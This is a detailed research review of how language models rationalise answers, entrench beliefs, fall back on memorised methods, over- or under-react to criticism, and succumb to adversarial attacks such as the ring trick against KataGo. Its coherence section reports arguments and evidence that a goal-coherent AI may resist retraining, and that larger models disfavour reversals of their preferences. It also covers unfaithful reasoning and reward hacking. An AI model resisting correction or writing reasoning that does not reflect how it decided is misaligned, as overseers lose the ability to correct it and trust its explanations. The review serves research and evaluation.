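### Reasoning written backwards from the answer

Training data is one possible source of rationalisation. Developers often have good answers to questions but no worked reasoning, so they give a model both the question and the answer and ask it to write the steps between them. They then train a second model on this reasoning. The second model has to reason without knowing the answer, but it learns from examples written by a model that could see it. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* deliberately used a similar setup to make models rationalise.

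Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly the visible answer shapes such reasoning:

- Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning, with more weight on rare words.
- Trajectory anchoring is the average drop in entropy at each word-piece when the model can see the answer. If two continuations are equally likely without the answer, the entropy is 1 bit. If seeing the answer makes the split 90/10, it falls to 0.47 bits, a drop of 0.53.
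- Probabilistic anchoring is how much more predictable the answer becomes once the reasoning is available. If the answer takes 2 bits per word-piece to specify from the question alone and 1 bit with the reasoning, the score is 0.5. Good reasoning also makes its answer more predictable, so only an unusually high score is suspicious.

An obvious precaution is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end. Peng and colleagues compared this instruction, and a more threatening version, with a plain request and with their own method. The table gives the scores, which they rescaled against reference cases.

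| Method | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Told to hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Threatened if it reveals the answer | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer removed a few of the answer's words from the reasoning but strengthened the answer's influence on each step. Peng and colleagues compare this to a finding from psychology that people who try not to think of a white bear think of it more. A model may have to keep track of an answer to avoid revealing it. The scores are consistent with this explanation but do not test it directly, because they measure how much the text depends on the answer, not what the model is keeping track of.

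Their own method first has the model write an outline of labelled steps, such as planning, inference and evaluation. Each step describes an operation, like "calculate the ratio", but does not give the result. The model then writes the full reasoning from the outline. It can still see the answer at both stages, which may be why anchoring fell but did not disappear.

Peng and colleagues next trained students on reasoning for 100,000 questions. This table shows accuracy on the competition problems of AIME 2025:

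| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| Plain request | 33.3 | 56.7 |
| Told to hide the answer | 35.0 | 52.5 |
| Threatened if it reveals the answer | 33.3 | 49.2 |
| Outline first | 40.0 | 56.7 |
| Outline first, with a specially trained teacher | 44.2 | 59.2 |

They argue that reasoning written backwards teaches a student to proceed directly and confidently to a conclusion. This works when the writer already knows the conclusion, but a student facing a hard problem needs to explore and abandon bad ideas. A student that has learned this style might pick an early guess and build an argument for it. The best version of the remedy recovered about 30% of the smaller model's loss.

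Rationalisation probably doesn't explain all of the fall from 70.0 to 33.3. The training questions contained little competition mathematics, so training on them might have lowered the score however the reasoning was written. The most relevant control used 16,000 questions and tested open-ended replies on the ArenaHard benchmark, where ordinary forward reasoning scored 45.2 and plain backward reasoning scored 44.0, a much smaller difference. The study also measured the students' accuracy, not whether their own reasoning defended an early guess. It makes a good case that data of this kind can harm a model, but the claim that such data teaches rationalisation is still an inference.

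### When a belief predicts its own change

Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely and expects to think it 80% likely after an hour of reflection. She should move to 80% now, because she already has whatever reason makes her expect the change. A rational forecaster's belief may rise or fall as she reasons, but she should not be able to predict the direction from her current belief. Probability theorists call this the martingale property.

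He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test for language models. For many questions, they record a belief before a piece of reasoning and a belief after it, both as probabilities. They then fit a straight line that predicts the change from the starting belief:

change = M × starting belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If M is positive, high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. Here are two imaginary reasoners, each answering four questions:

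| Question | Starting belief | Change, reasoner 1 | Change, reasoner 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.7 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

Reasoner 1's belief falls by 0.05 on average when it starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.05 on average when it starts at 0.7. The average change therefore increases by 0.10 when the starting belief increases by 0.40, so M is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. Reasoner 2 makes larger changes overall, but they average zero from either starting point, so M is 0. Reasoner 1's change on any one question may be correct, since the evidence might favour what it already believed, so the fault is visible only in the pattern across questions. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it can cover questions of value and judgement.

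He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions to accept or reject scientific papers. They used three system prompts, giving 54 combinations of model, task and prompt in which the model reasoned step by step. M was positive in 51 of them. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for disputed opinions. The forecasting average means that starting at 90% instead of 50% predicts an extra rise of about 1.5 percentage points at each step of reasoning, which can add up over a long chain of thought.

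On forecasting questions, higher values of M went with less accurate forecasts. Where M was near zero, forecasts were slightly better than always answering 50%, and where it was about 0.04 they were worse. For paper reviews, He and colleagues could not establish the same link, which they attribute to noise in acceptance decisions.

These results depend on how belief was measured. GPT-4o read each chain of thought and, after every step, gave a probability that it was prompted to assess for itself as an outside observer. The score therefore measures how the reasoning changes GPT-4o's estimates, which may not match the beliefs of the model that wrote it. If GPT-4o adjusts its estimates too slowly when the reasoning expresses a firm opinion, they will drift in a predictable direction even if the writing model's belief never changes. Two people rated about 20 problems each, and their probabilities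 correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72, so its estimates were at least not peculiar to it. Random error in the starting beliefs can't explain the positive scores, because it lowers M.

The results for one prompt are harder to reconcile with the method. It told models to argue only for their existing belief, which should have produced the most entrenchment, and on forecasting questions it did. But it also produced all three negative scores, all on paper reviews, and its average over all combinations was only 0.082, compared with 0.075 with no system prompt.

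*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied the score to reasoning models that searched for the best biochemical candidate as new data came in, and got the opposite result to He and colleagues. The models' changes of belief ruled out entrenchment, and the first update seemed to overwrite most of what a model had believed at the start. He and colleagues had studied reasoning without new outside evidence. The two findings are compatible if a model strengthens its opinion when it has only its own arguments to consider but gives it up readily when data arrives.

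### Is optimisation pressure the cause?

Howe and Carroll tested their model after successive rounds of training, but each round also strengthened a preference that the later instructions opposed. They did not run the same number of rounds with a reward unrelated to this preference, so their results can't separate the effect of the amount of training from the effect of what it taught. Rationalisation may also not require reinforcement learning. Howe and Carroll cite work by Chua and colleagues in which fine-tuning on harmful answers also led models to play down dangers in their reasoning.

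He and colleagues found some evidence in the other direction. DeepSeek R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, was significantly less entrenched than the other models. But it is only one model and differs from the others in many ways, and He and colleagues note that they did not study such training systematically. They also tested the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before OpenAI withdrew it. Its score on disputed opinions was 0.070, close to the 0.067 of a later version, although the prompts differed. Training that made the model flatter its users apparently did not make it much more attached to its starting beliefs.

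Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, come closest to isolating the effect of a reward for correct answers. They compared Qwen2.5-3B before and after RLVR on each of 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and algorithms. To test whether the answer depended on the written reasoning, they cut the reasoning off at each point, made the model answer, and measured how far the probability of its final answer differed from the probability with the full reasoning. The average of these differences is the causal importance of the reasoning, which is zero if the final answer is as probable before the model reasons as it is afterwards.

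The causal importance of the reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. On those tasks the model had in effect decided before it wrote its reasoning. The researchers also trained separate models to answer without reasoning. These models were about 5 points more accurate on average on tasks where the reasoning ended up with little causal importance and was too vague for another model to work out the answer from it. On the other tasks, the models trained with reasoning were 18 points more accurate.

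Rewarding a model for correct answers can lead it to write explanations that have little effect on those answers. This is a form of unfaithfulness, but it may not be motivated reasoning, since Yu and colleagues did not test whether the model resisted evidence against its answer. The decline occurred on fewer than half of the tasks.

The effect of reinforcement learning depended heavily on the model's starting point. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which causal importance had ended near zero and first trained the model on 64 examples of worked reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers left out. The same reinforcement learning then brought causal importance to about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the examples, and accuracy was also higher. Adding a reward for causal importance also raised it, without worked examples and with about the same accuracy as ordinary RLVR.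 Rewarding correct answers therefore doesn't force a model to decide first and explain later, but it does little to stop a model that already does so.

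## Altered problems and challenged answers

A model that depends on one familiar method should fail when a small change to the problem makes that method wrong. To test this, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American school competitions, and wrote two variants of each. The original method still solves the simple variant, while the hard variant looks much like the original problem but needs a different method.

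In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 ways to pick three neighbours, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12.

In the hard variant, the three present in a specific order. They must still be neighbours, but now the second presenter has to sit between the first and the third. Since order matters, there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possibilities. Any of the ten people can be in the middle, and the two neighbours can present in either order, which gives 20 successes. The answer is 20/720, or 1/36.

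Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12. It was right in half of its 20 attempts, and this error accounted for 30% of its mistakes, or about three attempts. The other seven failures had other causes.

The table gives accuracy for five of the 18 models tested, as a percentage:

| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
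| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning version | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2 | 82.8 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

All 18 models did worse on the hard variants than on the originals. The hard variants also require more advanced mathematics, so the drop doesn't prove that the models were rigid. The researchers read 20 errors each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to a memorised method or assumption. For most models, fewer than 10% of the errors repeated the original problem's answer.

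They also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly every model on the simple variants. On the hard variants it corrected many answers but made many others wrong, leaving most models with a net gain of less than 5 points. The result suggests that a familiar solution can mislead a model that would otherwise have succeeded, although any change of prompt can flip some answers.

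If models had memorised particular problems, their accuracy should fall most on variants of problems they had trained on. MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model, shows this pattern. On problems from MATH's training set, its accuracy fell from 32.3% on the originals to 7.3% on the simple variants, while on problems from the test set it rose from 5.2% to 7.8%. The stronger o1-mini does not show this pattern. Its accuracy on the hard variants was 15 percentage points lower than on the originals for training-set problems and 17 points lower for test-set problems. Both sets are public, so its developers might have trained on either, but there is no sign that memorised problems caused the drop.

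The two Gemini models allow a rough test of reasoning training. The reasoning version scored 14 points lower on the hard variants than on the originals, while the ordinary version scored 21 points lower. Google may have changed other things between the two versions, but this comparison does not support the idea that reasoning training makes models more rigid.

### Reasoning models and easy puzzles

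Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, using alterations that often make a problem easier. One puzzle asks how to make room for another car in a partly full car park with infinitely many spaces. In the famous version, the guests of a full hotel with infinitely many rooms have to move, but here the driver can take any empty space. Another puzzle starts with a pair of "permanently infertile" rabbits. A reasoning model concluded that the infertility must be temporary and calculated the population's growth with the Fibonacci sequence, as in the well-known problem.

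Jang and colleagues call it reasoning rigidity when a model understands a condition and then overrides it. They collected 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 puzzles. To exclude cases where the model had misunderstood the question, they had GPT-4o-mini check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response contained a step like one in the correct solution. Their main measure is accuracy among the responses that passed this check.

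That measure probably favours models that write little. Fifteen paragraphs may cover the whole of a short response, so the check tends to keep short responses that already contain the right solution. In a long response, they cover only the beginning. On the altered AIME problems, the measure puts the reasoning model QwQ-32B ten points behind Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but the difference in plain accuracy is only three points. The table gives plain accuracy for the two pairs that best isolate reasoning training:

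| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Altered AIME | Altered MATH-500 | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → QwQ-32B | 45.8 → 42.5 | 40.9 → 34.8 | 30.2 → 38.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 → DeepSeek R1 | 45.6 → 39.7 | 47.0 → 38.0 | 54.0 → 50.6 |

The reasoning models did worse in five of the six comparisons. But the stated margins of error are roughly 4 to 8 points per score, so most of these differences could be noise.

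Jang and colleagues found larger drops when they switched on a model's thinking mode. On the puzzles, accuracy fell from 67.7% to 37.2% for Qwen3-32B and from 73.3% to 52.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but stayed at about 66% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These comparisons show that longer reasoning can hurt accuracy, but because the model is the same in both modes, they don't show whether further training does.

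Smaller models gave mixed results on the altered AIME problems. Two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters beat the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size by 9 and 13 points, and two with 32 billion beat their ordinary counterpart by 3 and 6. With 7 billion parameters, all six specially trained models scored lower than the ordinary one. Five were 4 to 18 points behind, and the sixth scored only 4.9%, so low that some other fault seems likely. The comparison doesn't include the original problems, so it can't distinguish rigidity from a general loss of ability. It also doesn't show which part of training was responsible, although loss of entropy is one candidate.

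Some failures may be reasonable guesses about what the user meant, since a single odd condition in a famous problem could plausibly be a misprint. Jang and colleagues tried three added instructions, telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors and that it should follow the conditions as written. The most effective one raised its accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 30% to 43%, with no loss on the originals. If a model fails only because it assumes a misprint, its score overstates its rigidity. But even with the instruction, the model failed on more than half of the altered problems, compared with about a quarter of the originals.

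Limiting Qwen3-32B to 2,000 thinking tokens helped even more, raising accuracy on the altered problems to 51%. However, it cut accuracy on the original problems from 73% to 29%, so shorter reasoning is not a general remedy.

Some of the altered problems are also faulty. One asks for the solutions of

(x² + 2x + 1) / (x² − 1) = 2

and the answer key gives x = 3 and x = −1. But at x = −1 the denominator is zero, so only 3 is correct, and a model careful enough to exclude −1 would lose the mark. Of the six mathematics problems that the paper prints as samples, two others also have faults. One asks for the least value of a sum that has no least value, and the key to the other gives a minimum of 1/36 when 1/84 is possible. Six samples can't establish the error rate for all 84 problems, but the faults are common enough to cast doubt on differences of a few points.

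Both benchmarks tested models from early 2025 or before, so their scores don't describe current systems. They show that these older models sometimes solved the familiar problem instead of the one in the prompt, but they don't establish that training for reasoning made this more common.

### Stubborn and pliable at once

Altered problems test whether a model detects a new condition. Researchers can also challenge a model's answer and measure how far the model revises it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this mainly with Gemma 3 12B, which they asked to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options, adjusted to match how often it was right.

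A second prompt repeated the question and invited the model to change its answer. The researchers varied three things:

- The prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx".
- Another language model's advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was blank.
- The prompt gave the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100%.

The adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could set its answer and its accuracy as they liked. They also hid the first answer from the model, which would be impossible with people because people remember what they have just said.

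When the advice contradicted its first answer, the model changed that answer 85.0% of the time if the answer was hidden, but only 39.2% of the time if it was visible. With the first answer visible and no advice, the model never changed its answer.

The researchers then compared the model's final confidence in its first answer with the confidence that Bayes' rule would give. Suppose the model is 80% confident in B, and an adviser with 70% accuracy chooses A. The correct confidence in B is then

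0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

so the model should keep its answer. The table shows the average error in percentage points. A positive number means that the model was too confident in its first answer.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

Seeing its own first answer made the model overconfident, although it had learned nothing new. Contrary advice lowered its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the correct amount when that answer was hidden. The figure was 2.0 when the answer was visible, after the researchers allowed for the boost from seeing it.

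These two errors explain how one model can be both stubborn and pliable. In the example, confidence should fall by 17 points, from 80% to 63%. If the first answer is hidden, confidence falls 2.58 times as far, to about 37%, and the model switches. If the first answer is visible, the advice lowers confidence by about 34 points and seeing the answer raises it by 21, so it ends at 67%. This is close to the correct value only because the two errors nearly cancel. With weaker advice, the boost from seeing the answer would be the larger error, and the model would look stubborn.

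The model was also too easily swayed by poor advisers. On a question with two options, it should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. When its first answer was hidden, it switched more often than not unless its confidence was above 77% for an adviser with 50% accuracy, 92% for one with 60% and 96% for one with 70%. An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so it should have had no influence.

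Agreeing advice moved confidence by only 1.1 times the correct amount. Part of this asymmetry may arise because confidence can't exceed 100%. If the model started at 80% confidence and treated a 70% accurate adviser as 90% accurate, its confidence would fall by 2.9 times the correct amount after disagreement but rise by only 1.7 times the correct amount after agreement. The observed asymmetry was larger, so general gullibility probably doesn't fully explain it.

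Kumaran and colleagues tested several other explanations for the effect of a visible answer. On an easy task, they replaced the model's correct answer with a wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers, so it wasn't just copying the answer shown. To test whether the model relied more on text in the prompt than on its own memory, they also asked about invented cities and supplied all the latitudes in the prompt. The effect was about as strong as before.

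The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. The effect is therefore hard to defend as a sensible use of evidence, because another model's answer should carry at least as much new information as the model's own.

Kumaran and colleagues found the same attachment to a visible first answer in Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (2025) reports that 19 models also tended to favour their earlier choices. Asking a model how sure it is may not reveal the problem. Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that a model's stated confidence reflects its attachment to an answer more than the answer's chance of being right.

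The cause is still unknown. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that RLHF may make models defer too much to contrary advice. But they didn't compare models with and without RLHF, and ordinary sycophancy should also have made the model overreact to agreement. The model's attachment to its own answers could come from training on conversations in which speakers rarely contradict themselves, but they didn't test that either. The Martingale Score measures a related attachment to early beliefs, but it too has mostly been applied to finished models.

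### Losing patterns in Go

Tests of language models often leave room for argument about what the user meant or how good the advice was. The board game Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. Players take turns placing stones and capture an opponent's stones by surrounding them. The strongest programs are far better than any human, and most learn by playing against copies of themselves.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a leading open program. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it plays poorly enough that amateurs can beat it. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring, because KataGo fails to recognise the danger in time. Human experts have learned to do the same without a computer's help. Games between copies of KataGo had not exposed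 the weakness, presumably because neither copy could exploit it.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new opponents against each one. The table shows how often the new opponents won when the defended program used 65,536 visits per move, a measure of how much it searches before playing. KataGo needs only about 64 visits a move to play at a superhuman level.

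| Defence | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% |

In December 2022, KataGo's developer introduced the first defence by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with dangerous rings. KataGo stopped losing to the original opponent, but new opponents beat it with larger rings. One of them also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

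Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence, alternately training an opponent to beat the program and the program to beat that opponent. With a moderate amount of search, the final program usually beat all the earlier opponents, but the last opponent still won 42% of the time after using about a quarter as much computation as the defence. All the opponents used some version of the ring. People see only slight differences between the versions and find them equally easy to counter, but the program did not reliably apply what it had learned from one version to another.

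The third defence tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighbouring areas and so might misjudge a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, to professional strength. The transformer had the same weakness. They now suspect training by self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never see the positions that would correct its mistakes.

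Missing data is therefore part of the explanation, but adding examples of known attacks was not enough to remove the weakness. It is unclear whether optimisation pressure contributes, because these experiments didn't compare programs after different amounts of self-play. Training might make the weakness worse, or a program might have it from early on and never lose it.

The test is demanding because the attacker can practise against a program that doesn't learn from its losses. A human who lost to a ring would watch for it in the next game. But many deployed AI systems are also fixed between updates, and once someone finds an attack, others can copy it.

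The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a new opponent. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move, but only 4% at 4,096. The original opponent had won 97% against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. So training had given substantial protection even against an unfamiliar attack, provided KataGo could search enough.

Further training has also made language models more robust when it covered the right variety of cases. Gupta and colleagues varied the position of the cues, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues mixed arguments the model should resist with arguments it should accept. Covering enough variety is harder in Go, because there are too many possible attacks to list and finding them takes a lot of computation. In the nine rounds, it took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large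 enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program fully robust. They propose looking for more efficient ways to find attacks, and training programs against a varied population of opponents.

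## Whether errors become systematic or erratic

KataGo's weakness is systematic, because an opponent that has found the right ring of stones can use it to win game after game. Other failures are erratic, as when a model answers the same question correctly three times and wrongly the fourth. The difference matters for safety because a powerful system that reliably pursued a wrong goal could do far more harm than one whose mistakes were unrelated. Some researchers expect training to produce agents with coherent goals that they protect, while others expect systems to behave less coherently as they become more intelligent.

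### The money pump

The case for coherent goals draws on an argument from decision theory called the money pump. Suppose a person prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny to swap any drink for one they like better. They start with juice. A trader sells them coffee for a penny, then tea for another penny, then juice for a third. They now have juice again and three fewer pennies, and the trader can repeat the cycle. This can't happen to an agent with transitive preferences, which prefers tea to juice if it prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice.

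An agent with coherent goals might also protect them. If it prefers tea to juice and expects retraining to make it choose juice, then retraining leads to a worse result by its current preferences. This gives it a reason to resist retraining, unless it also values being open to correction.

The argument shows that a cycle of preferences can be costly, but not that training removes it. Training changes a model only through the situations it includes and the scores it gives. If no training task offers such a series of trades, or if the reward doesn't count the lost pennies, training doesn't penalise the cycle. An agent could also keep its preferences and limit the loss by refusing to pay for anything it has already given up. In the example, it would decline to buy back the juice and lose only two pennies.

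### The hot mess hypothesis

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher now at Anthropic, predicted the opposite in 2023. He proposed that the more intelligent something is, the less its behaviour looks like the pursuit of a single goal. He called this the hot mess theory, after the slang for a person whose life is in disorder.

His evidence was a small survey, described in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote. Four people listed 60 AI models, animals, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and another six ranked it by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

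These are the opinions of eleven people, who may simply find the aims of a clever entity harder to recognise. The question about coherence also combined several distinct properties, including whether an entity pursues one fixed goal and whether it undermines itself. A large company, for example, can pursue many goals without undermining any of them.

### Splitting the error

Hägele and colleagues replaced opinions with measurements of language models. They split a model's error into two parts:

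error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average across attempts. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error. They computed these quantities by sampling one fixed model repeatedly, whereas statisticians usually train a model several times.

Several versions of the formula gave similar results. The Brier score is the easiest to follow. Each answer becomes a list, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and the score is the sum of the squared differences between that list and the list for the right answer. The table applies it to a question with two options.

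| Attempts that are right | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0% |
| 10% | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |

On a single question of this kind, incoherence equals accuracy. For a set of questions, the researchers calculated incoherence by dividing the total variance by the total error. A model that is always right on nine questions and always wrong on the tenth has an incoherence of 0%, while one that is right half the time on all ten has an incoherence of 50%. So a harder set of questions can produce both lower accuracy and higher incoherence.

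The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, which were current in mid-2025 but have since been overtaken. They usually collected at least 30 attempts per question. The questions came from GPQA, which covers science, MMLU, a broad exam, and SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix 500 real software problems. The researchers also asked about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected, and counted the answer labelled safe as correct.

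### Reasoning length, difficulty and size

Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them and found that incoherence rose with reasoning length for every frontier model and task they tested. Difficulty could have explained this, since models usually reason for longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. On GPQA and SWE-bench, attempts longer than the median for their question were much more incoherent than shorter ones, although accuracy differed little.

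Length may still accompany incoherence without causing it, since an unsure model could both write more and change its answer more often. In support of this, raising the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much a model reasons, improved performance and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

The effect of model size on incoherence depended on question difficulty. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on the easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence rose, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but larger Llama 3 models were not more incoherent on the hardest questions. Accuracy improved with size throughout. These comparisons are between models of different sizes, so they do not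 directly show what happens when developers train one model harder.

Averaging several attempts reduced incoherence, as theory predicts. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged, while bias stayed the same. If squared bias and variance both start at 0.04, averaging four attempts cuts variance to 0.01 and incoherence from 50% to 20%. Averaging doesn't help when a model takes actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

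### Small networks that imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also tested whether a network learns the right goal before it learns to pursue that goal reliably. They generated 20,000 paths on which a simple program moved step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. They then trained networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the program's next step. Each trained network started from 4,096 different points and followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps.

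Larger networks ended closer to the minimum. Their squared bias fell much faster with size than their variance did, so incoherence rose. Hägele and colleagues conclude that larger networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to follow it reliably over a long sequence.

The networks always chose the most likely next digit, so repeated runs from the same point would be identical. The variance must therefore come from the different starting points, which makes it a different kind from the variance measured in language models. This can make a systematic failure look erratic. Suppose the minimum is at 0 and a network always stops 0.1 short of it. Runs that start on the left stop at −0.1, and runs that start on the right stop at +0.1. If half the runs start on each side, the average end point is 0, so the bias is zero and the incoherence is 100%, even though every run failed in the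 same way.

### What a higher share of variance means

The main criticism of incoherence as a measure is that it can rise even when a model's bias and variance both fall. Suppose squared bias falls from 0.04 to 0.01 and variance falls from 0.04 to 0.02. Incoherence rises from 50% to 67%, although the model is less erratic and its total error has fallen from 0.08 to 0.03. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time would have an incoherence of 0.

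Hägele and colleagues accept that the measure leaves out how often a model fails. In their revised blog post, they explain that they care mainly about what the errors look like. The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* calls the measure "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence", the term used in the conference listing's abstract. The new name is less likely to suggest that the model as a whole lacks coherent goals. The revised post describes the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent.

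Critics also object that the measure combines failures with different causes. A model might forget an instruction from thousands of words earlier, act without checking a fact it could have looked up, or resolve a conflict between two principles differently each time. All three can appear as variance, but they need different remedies. Repeating the instruction just before the model acts would help with forgetting, while a prompt to gather more information would help with the failure to check. Hägele and colleagues did not investigate what causes the variance, so their results can't show which of these failures is most common.

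They nevertheless think future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a goal nobody trained the model to pursue. Their example is a model that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

The experiments only weakly support this conclusion. A wrong answer to a science question usually reflects a lack of ability, whether or not the model repeats it, so a fall in bias on such questions is weak evidence about the model's goals. A model that behaved well in tests and pursued another goal elsewhere would show no bias in the tests. Hägele and colleagues also believe the rewards in their tasks had no serious flaws. They worry that systematic errors would come to dominate if rewards were badly specified, and reward hacking is a systematic error.

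One argument for expecting incoherence is that systems which optimise a fixed goal are a vanishingly small share of all possible systems. But so are systems that write grammatical English, and training produces those. Another argument is that random errors accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them. This is true, but consistent errors accumulate too, and can do so faster. Suppose each step adds an independent random error with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, plus a constant error of 0.1. After 100 steps, the constant errors add up to 10, which equals the standard deviation of the total random error. After 10,000 steps, the constant errors add up to 1,000, while the standard deviation of the total random error is 100.

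| Steps | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% |

Noise hides the constant push in a short task, but the push dominates in a long one. Real tasks are rarely this simple, and many errors have an upper limit. Still, the example shows that a trend measured over SWE-bench runs of at most 250 messages may not hold in much longer ones.

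### Evidence for coherent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reached a conclusion closer to the first prediction. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs. They tested whether each model's choices fit a single ranking.

Their statistical model gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

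Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. If the average utilities are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.25, the model should choose x 92% of the time. The better this formula predicts choices that the researchers held back, the more coherent the preferences.

The predictions became more accurate as models got larger. Cycles such as the one with tea, coffee and juice also became rarer, appearing in less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Tossing a coin for each choice would produce cycles in 25% of triples. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest measured utility more than 60% of the time.

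Mazeika and colleagues also looked for signs that models protect their preferences. They gave each model descriptions of futures in which its choice between two outcomes had reversed, and measured how it ranked them. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strong preferences. The argument about protecting goals predicts this, but the models were only choosing between descriptions. The researchers note that the result does not show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

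### Do the preferences survive rewording?

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ranked options the same way when the questions were presented differently. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long passages of software code. The rankings correlated strongly across all these versions, which is good evidence that they do not depend on one prompt. However, the tests covered only two models, and none of the changes altered what the options described.

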